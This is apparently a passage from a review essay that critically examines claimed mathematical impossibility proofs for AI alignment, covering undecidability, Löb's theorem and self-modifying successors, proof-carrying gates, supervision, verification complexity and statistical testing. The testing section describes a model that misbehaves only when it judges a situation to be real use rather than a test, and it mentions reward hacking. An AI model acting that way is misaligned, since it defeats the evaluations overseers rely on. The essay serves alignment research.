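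Both sides can use this result. People answered a generally undecidable question for every member of a finite class. But five-state machines are tiny, and settling them still took a large collaboration and many different techniques. A modern neural network is far bigger, so nobody should expect the same approach to scale.

### From undecidable to inevitable

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable and full control impossible. Their first premise is that any AGI must be computationally universal, meaning able to carry out any computation. The second is Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They infer that an AGI will run into such statements, have to fall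 back on heuristics, and therefore behave unpredictably. They argue that adding more controls wouldn't help, because any system of constraints would also have unprovable truths.

Gödel's theorem doesn't show that alignment is impossible, because an AI system can follow a rule without settling every mathematical question. An assistant that asks before deleting a file needs to know whether the user clicked "yes", and it can find that out without knowing whether some unprovable statement about numbers is true. The theorem would matter if the rule itself depended on such a statement, but nobody has shown that the rules people care about do.

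The formal proof, in the supplement *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, concerns whether an agent's outputs eventually settle down. It constructs an agent that simulates a Turing machine M, keeps changing its output while M runs, and gives a constant output once M stops. Deciding whether this agent settles down would mean deciding whether M stops, so no program can do it for every agent. The proof is correct up to this point. The supplement then states that, by the same proof, "steering an AI behaviour is equally impossible".

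That doesn't follow, and the agent in the proof is a counterexample. If someone adds a line of code that fixes the agent's output to a constant after an hour, the agent settles down whatever M does, and that person has steered it without predicting anything about M. The proof only rules out a method that works for every agent, so it doesn't support the further suggestion in ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* that, if the proof is right, researchers who think alignment is achievable in principle are pursuing "a target that doesn't exist".

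Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as unavoidable and propose to manage it by running many agents with different goals, so that none can dominate. In the supplement, they argue that the probability of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number if their objectives are independent. If each of ten agents has an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is 65%, and adding agents raises it. The proposal therefore works only if the harmless agents can stop the harmful ones. Independence is also doubtful, because many language models learn from similar data by similar methods.

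The researchers held ten ethical debates, on topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, once among proprietary models and once among open ones. The proprietary group included ChatGPT and LLaMA, and a human expert acted as provocateur. In the open group, they instructed two models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to argue subversive positions. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The researchers scored all 1,029 comments for shifts in meaning, tone and complexity, and counted a sharp combined shift as a change of opinion.

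The proprietary models rarely changed their positions, while the open models often did, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs. The open models' comments also spread over more than twelve clusters of meaning. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues read this variety as resilience, but it could as easily be a weakness, since the provocateurs got other models to accept or tolerate their arguments. The comparison is also hard to interpret because a person provoked the proprietary models and two models provoked the open ones. The proposal depends on some agents being able to prevent another from doing damage, which the debates didn't test.

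### Finite machines

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. It doesn't apply to a language model on its own, which reads at most a fixed amount of text (its context) and does a fixed amount of arithmetic to choose the next token (a word or part of a word). Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if the input to such a network is L bits long, somebody could in principle try all 2^L inputs and examine each output.

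In practice nobody could check every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 allow 10^5,000 of them. Requiring that a language model never produce a given output may also be the wrong standard. In the simplest setup, a program draws each token at random from probabilities that the network assigns, and none of these is exactly zero. Any sentence can therefore come out, though most have a negligible chance. A useful guarantee would limit the probability of the unwanted output.

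An agent runs a language model in a loop and lets it write notes to a file and read them back later. With unlimited storage, such a system can simulate any Turing machine, so undecidability applies again. Real storage is finite, which makes every question about the agent decidable in principle, but a memory of M bits has 2^M possible states, and checking them all is already hopeless at one million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Melo and colleagues point out in their preprint and in the expanded journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), that a computer able to check another one exhaustively would have to be much larger, and that checking the larger computer would require a still larger one.

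Melo and colleagues prove that no verifier works for every AI system by imagining a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined by operations that preserve those properties. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof of its properties.

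Their simplest example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. A last step that forces the output to lie between 0 and 1 guarantees a valid probability, whatever the network computes. More generally, a "judge" program inspects each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. This guarantee can be proved without understanding the network. Its usefulness depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues concede that defining one is the main difficulty.

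Properties proven for individual parts can also fail to hold when the parts are combined. Suppose one program moves old files into a temporary folder, and another empties that folder every night. Each works as designed, but together they delete a person's files. Anyone who builds a system from proven parts still has to prove that each way of combining them is safe.

For agents, they add the requirement that the system must always stop. They claim that this makes alignment decidable, though they note that it doesn't make the system aligned. But stopping on every input isn't enough to make alignment decidable when there are infinitely many inputs. The adding program from *Design, Implement and Verify* always stops, since it runs T for only *a* steps, yet it is undecidable whether such programs add correctly for every *a*. Alignment does become decidable if there is a fixed limit on the total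 number of steps, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

One mechanism they suggest, a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, supplies such a limit. Another gives the agent a utility U = R − C, where R is the reward for reaching a state and C is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. An agent that maximizes U will eventually prefer to stop. But this assumes that training has produced an agent that pursues the objective its designers gave it, which is what a verifier would have to establish.

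### One finite system and all of them

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting the question to finite machines also fails to avoid undecidability. The argument uses a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations among them. For example, the objects could be memory cells and moments in time, and the relations could record which symbol each cell holds at each moment. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no program can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure and no others, provided that the language can express at least one relation between two objects.

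The proof translates each Turing machine M into a sentence that describes a complete run of M. The sentence states that time and tape form a finite grid, that the run begins in M's starting state, that each moment follows from the last by M's rules, and that at some moment M stops. If M stops, some finite structure fits this description. If M runs forever, none does, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure. If a program could list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could run it alongside M. Eventually either M would stop or the negated sentence would appear on the list, which would solve the halting problem.

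Gumbau Mezquita grants that certifying one fixed finite system is decidable, but argues that an AGI that modifies itself could end up in any finite configuration, so a safety guarantee has to cover all of them. If so, Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty from the single system to the whole class.

Even if self-modification does create this need, there are two replies. First, an engineer can limit the size of the system. Only finitely many configurations fit in a given data center, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out checking them all, though that would take far too much computation to be practical. Second, the theorem shows only that no single method can find every sentence that holds in all finite structures. People can still prove that a particular sentence does, and mathematicians regularly do. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program works on lists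 of every length, or that a permission check guards every deletion no matter how many files the disk holds.

The same mistake affects Gumbau Mezquita's "trilemma" that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in reasonable time. Safety requires only soundness. A verifier that rejects many safe systems is inconvenient but still usable, as long as it certifies some useful system. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't prove that such a verifier would reject every capable system, and notes that the result about running time applies to the worst specifications, not all of them.

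### Programs that nobody wrote

The replies so far depend on the assumption that developers can choose systems they are able to check. *Design, Implement and Verify* explains that this works for ordinary software because programmers develop an understanding of why a program does what they want as they develop the program itself, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and trying to prove things about it.

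But AI developers do something close to that. They train a network to perform well, without choosing weights that are easy to reason about, and ask whether the resulting program is safe only afterwards. The network belongs to a narrow mathematical class, but this helps only if it makes the property in question easier to establish. Each pass through the network is certain to finish, and knowing this reveals almost nothing about whether the token it produces is part of a lie.

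This seems to be the best case for taking undecidability seriously, but it supports only a claim about present methods. The restrictions that let engineers get around Rice's theorem in ordinary software aren't yet available for the systems that matter most. That doesn't mean the theorems forbid checking a trained network. If researchers learned to train capable networks that came with a proof of safety, the objection would lose its force, and no theorem in this section rules that out. The worst case is also less remote than it may look, because developers who keep retraining until a network passes a fallible checker may end up selecting one that the checker gets wrong.

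Developers can still put a checkable guard around a network that can't be checked. A few lines of ordinary code can guard against deletions, but the best guards available against harm in general are themselves trained networks. Melo and colleagues mention Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block harmful outputs, as the closest existing match for their judge. They add that these filters come without provable guarantees because they are learned rather than written by hand.

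## Self-modification: whether a system can vouch for its successors

A proof that a program is safe covers only that program, so it no longer applies if an AI system rewrites its own code or is replaced by a system it designed. Some proponents of impossibility conclude that nobody can know whether a self-modifying system will stay safe, even with a proof that it is safe today.

The system could check each successor before switching to it, but not by predicting everything the successor will do, because a system that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The system therefore needs a more abstract argument, for example that the successor will act only in ways it has proved safe. Two theorems of logic make such arguments difficult.

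### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a program can list. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ. Since numbers can encode proofs, arithmetic can also express the sentence "T proves φ", which logicians write as □φ. T is consistent if it doesn't prove a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that T can't prove its own consistency:

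T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1)

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who relies on T would accept this for every φ, but T proves it only when T also proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but doesn't prove φ. Then we can add ¬φ to T without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system proves ¬φ, and therefore ¬□φ, the statement that T doesn't prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system would prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

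### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. An agent that acts only on what it can prove has trouble doing this, a difficulty now known as the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent design. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests better ones. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in a formal theory T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A simple verifier checks the proof, and if the proof is invalid, the agent takes the fallback. Anyone who trusts T can see that the agent's expected utility is never lower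 than the fallback's.

Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor with the same design and the same T, but a cleverer suggester.

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take either its own fallback or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that the action really will be at least as good.
3. The agent can't foresee which action the successor will choose, so it needs □φ → φ for every possible action, where φ says that the action is at least as good as the fallback.
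4. By Löb's theorem, T proves all these sentences only if it proves that every possible action, however destructive, is at least as good as the fallback.

The agent therefore rejects the successor, although people who trust T can see that the successor is just as safe as the agent. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes the same problem for a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine can't act on the report until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the same system.

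The agent can't avoid this problem by switching to a system with an axiom that everything the system proves is true, including what it proves using that axiom. Such a system would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how such trust goes wrong with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

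The agent can avoid the contradiction if each successor uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ reaches the same point after a thousand rewrites.

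None of this shows that a successor would be unsafe. The obstacle makes a proof-based agent too cautious. An agent that rejects every successor keeps running the program that people have already checked.

### Ways to trust a successor

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories in which each one can prove that the next is right about a restricted kind of statement. The statements must be claims that a condition holds at every time, and a program must be able to check the condition for any given time. One such condition is "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can use this sequence to justify an unlimited number of rewrites. The claim that somebody will eventually press a button isn't of this kind, so the sequence doesn't justify the reasoning that led to procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares regard this as a partial solution.

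Weaver instead introduces a notion of assertibility, meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. His system proves that all its theorems are assertible. It has no general rule for getting from "φ is assertible" to φ, so it avoids contradiction provided that the arithmetic axioms it starts from are true. A designer can then permit a machine to act on assertible sentences. The machine still can't prove that what is assertible is true, so the designer has to take that on trust.

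In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber proves that any such change is the best available, given the starting axioms and assuming they are consistent. The axioms also need to be true, because a false description of the environment can lead to a valid proof that a harmful change is useful.

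Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the Löbian obstacle too. To prove that a change is better than continuing, the machine has to compare it with what its present program would do later. But the machine can't rule out that its own proof system, T, is inconsistent, in which case the present program might "prove" anything and happen to choose the best possible policy. Some changes avoid this difficulty. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. The machine can prove that it should stop a lengthy set-up phase and start pressing, because no future policy could earn more, whatever the present program might prove. For harder cases, Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". That isn't quite right, because people can accept a successor on the basis of their trust in T, even though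 T can't prove itself trustworthy.

Probabilities offer another way to express trust. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. A natural requirement for self-trust is

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

so that if the reasoner learns that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it now gives φ at least about 95%. This fails for a sentence that says "my later probability for this sentence is below p". Anyone who learns that the later probability is above p knows that the sentence is false. The reasoner gets round this by conditioning on a slightly blurred version of its later probability, and with that change the self-trust theorem holds.

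*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) acknowledges that the method wastes computing resources and makes no decisions, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The theorem also covers only the same reasoner at a later time, not a successor with a different design. It doesn't cover goals either, so a successor can have accurate beliefs and use them for something its predecessor wouldn't want. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) partly fills this gap with sketches of results for agents that maximize expected utility. However, using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Christiano and colleagues, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost its original form.

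### Must a certified system stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita makes a broader claim, that no algorithm of any kind can certify in advance that a general system will stay safe as it changes. The argument represents self-modification as an operator Φ, a computable rule that turns each program *x* into its successor Φ(*x*). P is a safety property that depends only on what a program does. Call *x* stable if *x* and Φ(*x*) both have P or both lack it. The theorem states that no program can decide for every *x* whether it is stable, given three conditions:

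- The successor's behavior depends only on the behavior of *x*, not on how somebody wrote the code.
- A program that never produces an answer lacks P, and so does its successor.
- At least one program that has P has a successor that lacks it.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to stability itself, and it is correct. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that nobody can decide whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor, and that a system can be certified permanently only once its behavior has stopped changing. Since a general system keeps changing, "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever".

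Neither conclusion follows. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program has P if it gives an answer to every input. Each successor keeps its predecessor's answer to the input 0 but runs forever on every other input, so no successor has P. Anyone who knows that a program is safe also knows that its successor won't be. Stability is undecidable here only because nobody can tell, for every program, whether it is safe to begin with.

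A small change to the example refutes the second inference. P stays the same, but Φ now produces a successor that first runs its predecessor on the input 0. If the result is 0, the successor runs forever. Otherwise it gives its predecessor's answer to each input, plus one. All three conditions hold, since a program that always answers 0 has P and its successor doesn't. But if we start with a program that always answers 1, its successor always answers 2, the next always answers 3, and so on. The behavior never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that every version has P.

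### Successors that carry proofs

Builders can also choose the rule by which a system changes. Suppose every replacement must go through a small program, the gate, which the system can't alter. The system may propose any successor, but it must include a proof in T that the successor has P and doesn't bypass the gate. The gate installs the successor only if the proof is valid. If the first program has P, T's theorems are true and the hardware works, then every later version also has P. Programmers use the term "proof-carrying code" for software that comes with such a proof.

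This avoids the Löbian obstacle because no version has to prove that T is trustworthy. Each proof concerns what one program does while it runs, and the gate checks the next program when it arrives. The people who install the gate still have to trust T, as they would for any proof. The current version can keep working while the gate checks the next one, so no unchecked version runs.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if builders restrict Φ to "a small, fixed set of permitted transformations", but counts this as a loss of generality. How much generality the system loses depends on the property. It loses almost none if the property is that an assistant never deletes a file without approval. The same permission program can guard any successor, so a single proof covers them all. The set of permitted successors is infinite and includes a guarded version of every possible program.

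With other properties, the loss is real. Suppose P again means answering every input, and list all the programs that T proves to have P. Then write a program whose answer to the number *n* is one more than the *n*th listed program's answer to *n*. If T is right about the listed programs, the new program also answers every input, but it differs from each of them on at least one input. The gate would therefore reject it and every other program that behaves the same way. This particular program has little practical use, but the gate would also reject a useful, safe successor if nobody could find the proof.

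### Does the supervisor need a supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita also considers using one AGI to supervise another, but argues that a weaker supervisor can monitor only part of the system's behavior, so the system can misbehave elsewhere. On this argument, a supervisor strong enough to monitor everything must itself be a self-modifying AGI. It then needs its own supervisor, and however many supervisors are added, the last one is uncertified.

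A weaker supervisor can judge a system by checking a proof about its behavior, not only by sampling that behavior, as the argument assumes. A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it, so a simple checker can supervise a much more capable prover without needing to modify itself.

Jared Davis built a theorem prover that works this way. *Milawa*, the project's web page, says the prover starts with a proof checker, A, that is short enough for people to verify by reading it. A then verifies a more powerful checker, B, which verifies C, and so on. Each new checker accepts only formulas that A also accepts, so A never has to prove that its own theorems are true. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* puts the code on which everything depends at about 2,000 lines, and *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (2015) extends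 the evidence for the prover's soundness down to the machine code. People still have to trust the logic and the hardware.

Milawa's checkers have an exact definition of a valid proof, but supervisors of AI systems often have to judge things they can't define exactly, such as whether advice is honest or a plan is harmful. Gumbau Mezquita applies the argument to research on scalable oversight, which aims to let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, for example by having two systems debate. These methods don't produce proofs, so they can't offer the same guarantee as a proof checker. They may still catch most serious failures, and the theorem has no bearing on how often they do.

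### Trained successors

Developers choose the successors of today's AI systems by training a new network, testing it and deciding whether to release it, rather than by proof. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need very high confidence in a property of a successor's source code. Getting that confidence from formal logic is realistic for a permission program, but much less so for a trained network.

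Developers therefore can't certify the next model because they lack a formal statement of most alignment targets and a way to prove such a statement about a network, not because of the Löbian obstacle. Where they have both, the proof can still hold after the network is replaced. If a company retrains its file assistant every month but leaves the permission program unchanged, the proof about deletions holds for each new network. The company still has to test each new network for honesty.

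## Limits of testing and of feasible verification

A company testing a new network for honesty can try only a small share of the inputs the network will meet in use. A finite network has finitely many possible inputs, so computability theory does not rule out checking them all, but doing so may take far more computation than anyone has available. Some researchers therefore argue that alignment is out of reach because it would require too much computation or data.

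### What a clean test run establishes

If a network fails in a fraction *p* of real uses, the chance that testers see no failure in *n* uses picked independently at random is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 such tests the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

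Running three billion tests may be feasible. If each takes a second, a thousand copies of the network can finish them in about five weeks. Grading the results is harder, because somebody has to recognize every failure, and a subtle lie may look like a good answer. People also find new uses for a network after its release, and the old tests don't cover these.

Testers can set a tighter bound on serious failures if they know where those failures can occur. Suppose an assistant can do serious damage only when it handles a deletion, which comes up once in a thousand uses. Then 10,000 tests on deletions without a serious failure would put the upper bound at about 300 serious failures in a billion uses. This bound depends entirely on the assumption that serious failures occur only during deletions.

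The calculation doesn't hold if the network behaves differently during tests. Suppose it misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real use, and it misclassifies 1% of tests that way. Then only 100 of 10,000 tests show how it behaves in real use, and the limit on its failure rate rises to 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. If it recognizes every test, clean results provide no evidence about its behavior in real use. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Testers can replay records of real use, which are harder to distinguish from real use. But a test of whether an agent would steal money has to involve fake money, which the agent may detect.

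*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to training. A network would need about a million real examples to encounter a one-in-a-million disaster, so Yao concludes that nobody can collect enough data to make AI safe against rare disasters. But developers can also train a network on simulated disasters, just as pilots practice engine failures in simulators. The argument is stronger for disasters that nobody has imagined, because developers can't simulate them.

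### Checking every input without trying it

A verifier that reads a network's weights can cover a whole range of inputs without trying them one by one. Computer scientists describe the difficulty of such work using the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. "Does this network ever give a forbidden output?" is typically in NP, because an input that produces such an output proves the "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

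*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of neural networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs) is NP-complete. A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A small construction shows why this is hard. A classic NP-complete problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Let the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network that adds up one such unit for each condition outputs the number of failed conditions. It can output 0 only if some choice satisfies the whole list, so a fast way to tell whether a network can ever output 0 would also solve the classic problem. (If inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, a few more units can penalize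 the values in between.) Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer of units between input and output.

Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified 45 real networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Since every ReLU is either active or inactive, a naive method could have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Within each case the network is linear, so a standard algorithm can check it. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and for many ReLUs it never has to. The researchers used it to prove, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex*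 (2026) builds on the method to verify convolutional networks, which developers often use for images.

NP-hardness therefore doesn't determine how hard any particular network is to check. But a network of 300 units is tiny compared with a language model. Engineers can also write "far enough away" as an inequality about the inputs, but nobody knows how to do that for honesty.

### Agarwal's trilemma

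Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, the three properties in Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma. It would have to certify every aligned system and no misaligned one, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Any two of the properties are possible together:

- Reluplex is sound and complete for simple properties over a bounded range of inputs, but its worst-case running time is exponential.
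- A program that quickly computes rough limits on a network's outputs can be sound and tractable. It isn't complete, because it withholds the certificate whenever the limits are too loose.
- A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but obviously not sound. Agarwal also puts RLHF scores and safety benchmarks in this group.

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a procedure with all three properties for ReLU networks. For systems with unlimited memory, undecidability rules one out even if P = NP. Agarwal adds a statistical argument that a sound and tractable procedure must be incomplete. For example, suppose a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and that it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A verifier that tries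 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same outputs from both, so if it is sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one.

The statistical argument applies only to verifiers that learn about a system by trying inputs, such as outside auditors who can only send prompts to a company's model. A verifier that reads the code can look up the threshold. Agarwal claims that the statistical limit would remain even if P = NP. This is wrong for verifiers that read the weights, because if P = NP, there would be a fast, sound and complete check of the properties that Reluplex handles. The trilemma still holds, because NP-hardness is enough to support it.

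Agarwal tested the trilemma on a network with 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both its inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which starts from a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. These ranges always contain the true values but can be much too wide, because the method ignores that different units depend on the same inputs. (If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the method can give *x* − *x* a range from −1 to 1.) The verifier certified boxes that covered up to 49% of the region and failed on boxes that covered 64% or more.

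Agarwal takes this to confirm that a sound and fast verifier must reject some good systems. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may violate the property somewhere, in which case the verifier was right to refuse to certify it. The certified part also contains infinitely many inputs, which no verifier could have checked one by one.

As with Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma, safety requires only soundness, so a developer can accept an incomplete verifier.

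### Yao's proofs

Yao claims more broadly that five "pillars of impossibility" each rule out safe, highly capable AI. One pillar is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. coNP, the counterpart of NP, is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here, that proof is a single input on which the system acts unsafely. To show coNP-completeness, Yao turns a logical formula with *m* variables into a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is then safe on all 2ᵐ inputs only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. Yao assumes that the system is flexible enough to represent any such formula, and that "safe" means safe on every input.

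Yao also claims that tolerating a small error rate doesn't help, but the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, which is too low to allow even one bad input. Yao's standard for high-stakes systems is one error in a billion. Once *m* reaches 30, there are more than a billion inputs, so a system with one bad input meets this standard if all inputs are equally likely. The proof therefore doesn't apply to this standard for large systems. About three billion random tests without an error would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it.

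Another of the five claims is that robustly safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost certainly miss them, but the proof fails. Yao defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε. If a network's margin is larger than ε, any small enough change to its weights keeps the margin above ε, so the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's simulation, which used a looser standard of safety, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies passed. Even zero volume wouldn't show that training would miss safe networks, because training doesn't pick weights at random.

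### The cost of agreeing on values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of communication. *N* agents, some of them people and some AI systems, exchange messages about *M* objectives. They stop when, for each objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. The agents reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Even so, in the worst case they have to exchange at least on the order of

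*M N*² log(1/ε)

bits. The proof in the first version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gives each agent a private random number and asks the group to agree on a scaled sum of them all. Nobody can work out another agent's number without receiving information about it.

Nayebi infers that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. For 100 agents, a million objectives and a tolerance of 0.1%, it gives about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, if we ignore the constant factor. That would be a lot for human raters to provide, but computers routinely exchange this much. The amount actually needed may be far more, but this bound doesn't show that. It implies intractability only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for example if people need a separate objective for every possible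 state of the world.

Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only by a tiny probability ν, they need at least on the order of 1/ν samples, and ν can shrink exponentially as the number of possible states grows. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The proof shows that sampling misses rare cases, much as the 3/*n* calculation does. Failure would also require something that pushes the system toward the unsampled cases. In one of Nayebi's examples, the calculated number of steps for two agents exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, but this figure is an upper limit for one protocol, and another might need far fewer steps.

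Overall, Nayebi considers alignment "tractable in principle" if people settle on a few objectives and concentrate oversight on the situations where safety is most at stake. Some alignment targets may need less agreement than this. For example, a file assistant can ask before each deletion without agreeing with its owner about what any file is worth.

### Users who mean harm

Some theorems concern people who try to misuse a model. As Großmann reports, Ball and colleagues (2026) prove that there are computational barriers to filtering all harmful content out of a language model's inputs or outputs. Wolf and colleagues (2023) prove, within their theoretical framework, that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, a long enough prompt can bring that behavior out.

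Even a model that nobody can trick may have to choose between helping honest users and denying help to dishonest ones. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot which tactics a hostile coworker might use. A worried employee could ask this, and so could a bully looking for ideas. They model the situation as a zero-sum game, in which whatever a defender gains an attacker loses, with an AI that can compute things that neither player can. They prove that three conditions can't all hold:

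1. In every game, the advice lets the defender work out an optimal strategy.
2. In at least one game, the advice isn't enough for the attacker to work out an optimal strategy.
3. The AI can't tell who is asking, so both players get the same advice.

Playing optimally often means choosing at random among several moves with the right probabilities. The attacker's optimal probabilities must make all the moves in the defender's optimal strategy equally good for the defender. Anyone who knows the defender's optimal strategy can therefore find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which researchers believe is an easier kind of problem than finding either strategy from scratch. The proof assumes that the attacker has at least as much computing power as the defender.

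Public advice can still do more good than harm. In a zero-sum game, an optimal strategy guarantees the defender a certain average result whatever the attacker does, and the defender may have been doing worse without the advice. An AI can also help one side by choosing what to reveal. In one of the paper's examples, four situations are equally likely. The defender has a winning move in two of them, and the attacker has a winning move in the other two. Each side wins half the time if the AI always reveals the situation, but the defender wins three-quarters of the time if the AI reveals only the two situations that favor the defender.

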